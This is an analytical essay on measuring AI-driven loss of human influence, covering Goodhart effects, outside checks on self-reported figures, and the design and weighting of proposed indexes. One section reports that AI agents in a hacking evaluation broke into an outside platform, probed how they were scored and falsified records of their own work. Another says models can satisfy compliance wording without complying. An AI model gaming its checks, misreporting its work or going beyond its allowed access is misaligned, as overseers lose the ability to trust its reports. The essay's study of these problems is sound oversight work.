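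Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure works in the usual range and fails outside it. Among offices that override between 1% and 5% of drafts, a higher rate might well indicate more careful reading. But if the software is wrong about 5% of claims, a perfect reviewer would override only 5%. At an office with a rate of 30%, at least five in six overrides must reject a correct draft. A regulator who used that office as a model for others would spread bad practice.

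A rule that requires human sign-off is a good example of the causal kind. Before the rule, officials might sign only the letters they have thought about, so signatures are a fair guide to judgement. Once officials have to sign every letter, the number of signatures rises without any increase in judgement, because the regulator has changed the measure but not what used to produce it.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A software supplier whose contract required an override rate of at least 5% could do much the same by leaving an obvious mistake in one draft out of twenty. Officials would correct the mistakes, and the corrections would count as overrides.

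Optimizing for a measure can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a high score is still good news, though less good than it looks. If a few errors are enormous, and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, a higher score can mean a worse true result among the top scorers. For example, a logging fault that recorded every keystroke as a correction would put an office at the top of the national table for overrides, so it makes sense to investigate the best results before rewarding them.

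### Where the distortion comes from

Firms that report on themselves can change a figure without lying by choosing what to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced such a choice in June 2026 when it estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. According to a July 2026 article in eWEEK, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR disclosed the difference, but a firm reporting how often people overrule its product would face similar choices and might publish only the more flattering result.

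Firms sometimes publish unwelcome figures. *Who's in Charge?*, by Anthropic researchers, reported that conversations in which the user showed signs of moderate vulnerability had risen to about 4% of its feedback sample by November 2025. But Anthropic holds the conversations, so outsiders couldn't check a more favorable figure if the company published one.

Government agencies can improve their figures by reclassifying systems. The US federal count of high-impact uses would be about a quarter higher if it included the 110 systems that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. To check those decisions, an outsider could classify a random sample of the systems without seeing the agencies' answers.

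Reviewers can learn to recognise a test. Suppose the invented claimants in the benefits office all have new case numbers and no payment history. Officials recognise half of them as fakes, check those carefully and catch every error. They catch only 30% of the errors in all other claims. The measured catch rate is then 65%, more than double the real rate. A second team could expose the gap by re-examining a random sample of genuine claims.

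Honest training can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant note that if a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils' results on two related tests become less informative about each other. Officials who practise on planted errors may likewise get better mainly at spotting planted errors. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that such tests can miss an organisation that responds slowly after a reviewer correctly reports a problem.

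The AI systems themselves can also distort the data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, on the false assumption that the scorer would inspect them. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

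Deliberate manipulation of scores by models is a recent development. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training pushes a model too hard towards an imperfect score. It said its results were unlikely to reflect deliberate manipulation because its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and that its findings might break down once models became powerful enough.

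The benefits office depends on its software to record which claims the software selected, what it showed the official and how long the official took. A log that a system can alter is poor evidence about that system, so the office should store its logs where the software cannot change them. The OpenAI agents' behaviour does not show that office software would falsify its logs, because the agents were trying to pass a test and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

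A model can also mislead without altering any record. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), which studies financial decision systems, argues that if a model both follows a policy and interprets what compliance means, the policy becomes a proxy for the model to satisfy. The model may use the right regulatory phrases and layout, which normally accompany real compliance but can appear without it under stress. If the office required its software to refer doubtful claims to an official with an explanation, an auditor who counted explanations would learn very little about whether the software was complying.

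### Checking growth from space

Economists have faced a similar problem with growth figures, which governments report themselves and often want to inflate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places generally become brighter as their economies grow, and governments cannot easily fake the satellite measurements.

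Martinez used democracies to establish how much reported GDP normally rises with a given increase in light, and found that it rises more in autocracies for the same increase. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Democracies made up five of the twenty fastest-growing economies in the official figures, and ten after Martinez's adjustment.

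Martinez found that economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap, which could have arisen if dictatorships had more growth in activities that produce little light. The timing of the gap is better evidence of manipulation. An April 2018 version of Martinez's paper reports that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections.

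The exaggeration is also concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot easily verify. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as international trade. All this evidence describes a pattern across many countries, so it doesn't prove that any particular government lied.

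A similar check on an AI indicator needs a second measure that moves with the reported figure and that the reporting organisation does not control. The table lists some candidates inferred from the night-light method, none of which has been tested in a comparable study.

| Reported figure | Outside measure | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI systems an agency lists | Its payments to AI suppliers | Large payments and a short list |
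| An organisation's rating of its own dependence on AI | Its output while its AI supplier is down | Output collapses although the rating is low |
| Claim that a person considers every job application | Matched test applications from researchers | Rejections within seconds, at any hour |
| Share of decisions an office says are correct | A separate body's decisions on a random sample | Far more errors than the office reports |

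Only the organisation or its supplier has records of override rates, signing times, the contents of private chats and the options that software discards before anybody sees them, so these are much harder to check. If AI indicators follow the pattern of growth figures, most of the distortion will be in these measures.

Martinez also had a group of countries whose figures he could treat as reasonably honest, but there is no such group for AI indicators. A regulator could create one by auditing a few dozen randomly chosen offices in detail, then use those offices to learn how the reported figures normally relate to the outside measures. It would also have to be careful about rewarding anyone for the outside measure, because that could be manipulated too. If aid donors paid governments for brightness, some governments would leave street lights on unnecessarily to raise the measurement.

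### The power that comes with measuring

A system for measuring lost influence can itself become a source of infrastructural power. One possible example is the Cultural Human Influence Index, which *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes as a measure of how far culture remains under human control. One of the index's four parts is the share of social time that people spend with other people rather than with AI systems. To estimate this share, Sahoo would supplement surveys with logs from people's devices, under privacy rules set by citizens' assemblies.

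Those logs would show who talks to whom, for how long and through which device. A government that held them could find lonely people and offer help, or find organisers and watch them. The population registers that Mann's theory covers can likewise be used for both help and surveillance. The index could therefore show that people still had plenty of influence while the logs collected for it gave the state a new way to reach them.

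Whoever runs the system also decides what counts. Sahoo defines meaningful human oversight partly by a minimum override rate. If an assembly set that minimum at 3%, the careful reviewer from the earlier example would fail despite catching 80% of errors, because she had to override only 0.8% of the improved software's decisions. The reviewer who rejected 4% at random would pass, so offices would soon learn to employ reviewers who do the same.

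An independent evaluator solves only part of this problem, because evaluators need access. OpenAI let METR's team into its offices for six days and gave it more than a thousand full records, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says it mentioned every important removal. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. There were far too many records for people to read, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

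A measuring body can limit its own power by collecting less. A random sample of an institution's decisions would be enough for most of the indicators in the previous sections, so nobody would need to log every citizen's conversations. It would also help if separate bodies defined the measures, collected the data and decided what to do about the results.

### Indexes and dashboards so far

Governments and newspapers like a single number, and several people have tried to supply one. The most carefully reasoned proposal is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues. They point out that the Human Development Index drew attention to health and education as well as income, and hope that an index of AI power could shift attention from what AI can do to who controls it.

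Their index would describe the power of one group over another, starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each relationship has six dimensions, which come mostly from the political scientist Robert Dahl. For a technology company's power over a university, they might be:

- the company's resources, such as money and computing power
- the means it uses, such as research grants and job offers
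- which of the university's choices it can affect
- how much it changes the probability of each choice
- what exerting this influence costs the company
- what complying costs the university

Four groups have twelve such relationships, counting each direction separately, so even the simplest version needs 72 entries, none of which has a value yet. Kim and colleagues follow a ten-step handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their paper covers the first step, the theoretical framework. They propose that a panel of experts choose the indicators through repeated anonymous rounds. Later steps include filling gaps in the data, setting weights and testing how much the results depend on those choices.

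Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, for example, the number of press releases a company issues is an imperfect guide to its influence over the political agenda. They also doubt that the six dimensions are comparable enough to add together, and would publish detailed profiles and a written report alongside any summary.

The index is also hard to use for gradual disempowerment because it defines power as a relation among human actors. It could show owners gaining influence over everyone else, but it doesn't measure influence that passes to AI systems or that people lose without anyone gaining it.

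*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard on gradual disempowerment that shows key indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society alongside recent news. Keeping the indicators separate avoids the problem of weighting them. But the dashboard is meant to measure AI's influence over important functions, which is closer to measuring AI's reach than what people have lost.

ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* gives a single score from 0 to 100 for the percentage of consequential decisions that people delegate to AI across nine areas, including content moderation, credit, medical diagnosis and hiring. ThinkWright compares it to the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The comparison is unconvincing because carbon dioxide molecules are all alike, whereas decisions as different as deleting a rude comment and diagnosing a tumour each count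 as one.

The project closest to this subject is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which seems not to have appeared. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that another co-author, Deger Turan, was trying to make one with others. Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, which in July 2026 listed indexes on AI diffusion, readiness for advanced AI and threats to US democracy, but none with that name. Duvenaud had warned that the work would be hard, because somebody must define what it means for a group to want something and then ask what would have happened otherwise.

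The project could be modelled on Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, for which political scientists chose 39 indicators in six areas. Each question asks whether a specific, observable event will happen within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* regards this as an advance on indices that rely heavily on expert opinion, since such opinion may not persuade a sceptic. A version for AI might include a question on whether a national court will overturn a benefit decision by the end of 2028 because no person had read the file. Such questions have clear answers, but gradual disempowerment may produce few events to ask about. For example, officials might slowly stop reading files without any case reaching a court.

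### Averaging 90, 90, 90 and 10

Sahoo's cultural index has no data either, but it does have a formula:

*C* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*

*P* is the human share of the works people pay attention to, *S* is the share of decisions about what reaches an audience that people meaningfully oversee, *R* is the share of social time spent with people, and *D* compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. The weights *w* add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would set them.

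Suppose a country scores 90 for *P*, *R* and *D* but 10 for *S*. People still write most of the songs and spend most of their time with one another, but software chooses nearly everything that reaches them. With equal weights, the index is

(90 + 90 + 90 + 10) / 4 = 70

A country with 70 on all four parts gets the same result, although it has nothing like the first country's problem with agenda control. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, does distinguish them:

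(90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52

The second country still has 70. Multiplying penalises an uneven profile, as it did in Soifer's formula for state power. The choice between the two averages depends on whether a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Here it probably doesn't, since writing songs gives people little influence over culture if software keeps the songs from reaching listeners.

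A stricter approach sets a minimum for each part. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for approving high-risk AI systems, does this so that high accuracy cannot make up for weak human control. Our first country would fail on *S*, whatever its other scores. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose every minimum.

Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third country scores 65 on everything. With equal weights it ranks below the first country, 65 to 70. If *S* has a weight of 40% and the other parts have 20% each, the first country drops to 58 and the third stays at 65. Assemblies have a better claim than officials to choose the weights, but they should do so before anyone sees the scores, because a government that knew the scores could campaign for the weights that suit it.

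Some comparisons do not need weights. A country with 80, 80, 80 and 5 is worse off than the first country on every part, so it ranks lower under any sensible formula. But in most pairs, each country will be ahead on something, so without weights the ranking is only partial. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* finds the same for its measure of what people can guarantee, and concludes that such a ranking cannot by itself support a single index or a threshold.

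Reach, dependence, redirection and responsiveness are even less suited to averaging, because the meaning of each depends on the others. If each property is scored so that 100 is best for human control, the well-run ministry whose AI system drafts every rule might get 0 for reach, 80 for its ability to manage without the system, 90 for redirection and 90 for responsiveness. A ministry that uses no AI and ignores the public would get 100, 100, 100 and 10, which is a higher average.

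| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts every rule, and the ministry follows public wishes | 65 | 0 |
| No AI, and the ministry ignores the public | 77.5 | 56 |

Both averages give a more favourable score to the ministry that ignores the public, because they wrongly treat reach as a loss in itself. It would be better to leave reach out of the score and use it to decide which institutions to examine.

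A national score also hides who has the influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that its own 0-to-1 score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter, and that the score doesn't show how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. A country could score 60 because everybody has moderate influence or because a few people have nearly all of it. If a newspaper wants one number, it would probably be more useful to report the lowest score in the profile, and name the institution it comes from, than to report any average.

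### Where to draw the line

Some indexes also set thresholds for concern. AI Dominance Monitor, an anonymous hobby website where an AI model makes the assessment, labels scores from 61 to 85 "High" and those from 86 to 100 "Critical". More serious proposals have no better evidence for their cut-offs. Sahoo leaves thresholds to the assemblies and lists empirical validation as future work. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists thresholds among the things researchers still have to develop.

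To validate a threshold for permanent loss of control, researchers would need to compare institutions that crossed it and never recovered with others that stayed below it and kept control. No such set of cases exists. The nearest substitutes, such as doctors who lose a skill or states that depend on oil revenue, involve losses that are smaller or different in kind. If a whole society had crossed the threshold, there might also be nobody able to act on the finding.

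Borrowing rates from other fields does not solve this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models the number of years until a loss becomes irreversible, and assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year. It bases this rate partly on research in which organisations lost 5% to 15% of their knowledge during outsourcing. At 8% a year, capacity would halve in just over eight years. The paper tests rates from 3%, at which halving would take about 23 years, to 15%, at which it would take a little over four.

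The same calibration cites a finding that people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month. At that rate, they would lose 72% to 86% of it in a year, which is hard to reconcile with 8%. The model may be useful for comparing remedies, but its dates should not be used to set deadlines.

Narrower thresholds are possible. Suppose officials used to make mistakes on 3% of claims, and the new software makes them on 5%. If reviewers catch 40% of the software's errors and add none of their own, mistakes remain on 3% of claims, the same as before. An office whose reviewers catch less than 40% is serving claimants worse than it did without the software. Anyone can check this threshold against the records, but it concerns the quality of decisions, not who controls them.

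An alarm can also mark a change too large to be chance, whether or not the change is irreversible. Sahoo proposes a version in which a regulator must investigate if any part of the index falls by more than a set amount within twelve months. Applying the rule to each part separately prevents a good average from hiding a bad score. But with a limit of 5 points, a score that falls 4 points a year can go from 90 to 30 in fifteen years without triggering the rule. Fixed warning levels, which Sahoo also proposes, might catch the fall eventually. Comparing each year's score with a fixed starting year, as well as with the year before, would catch it in the second year.
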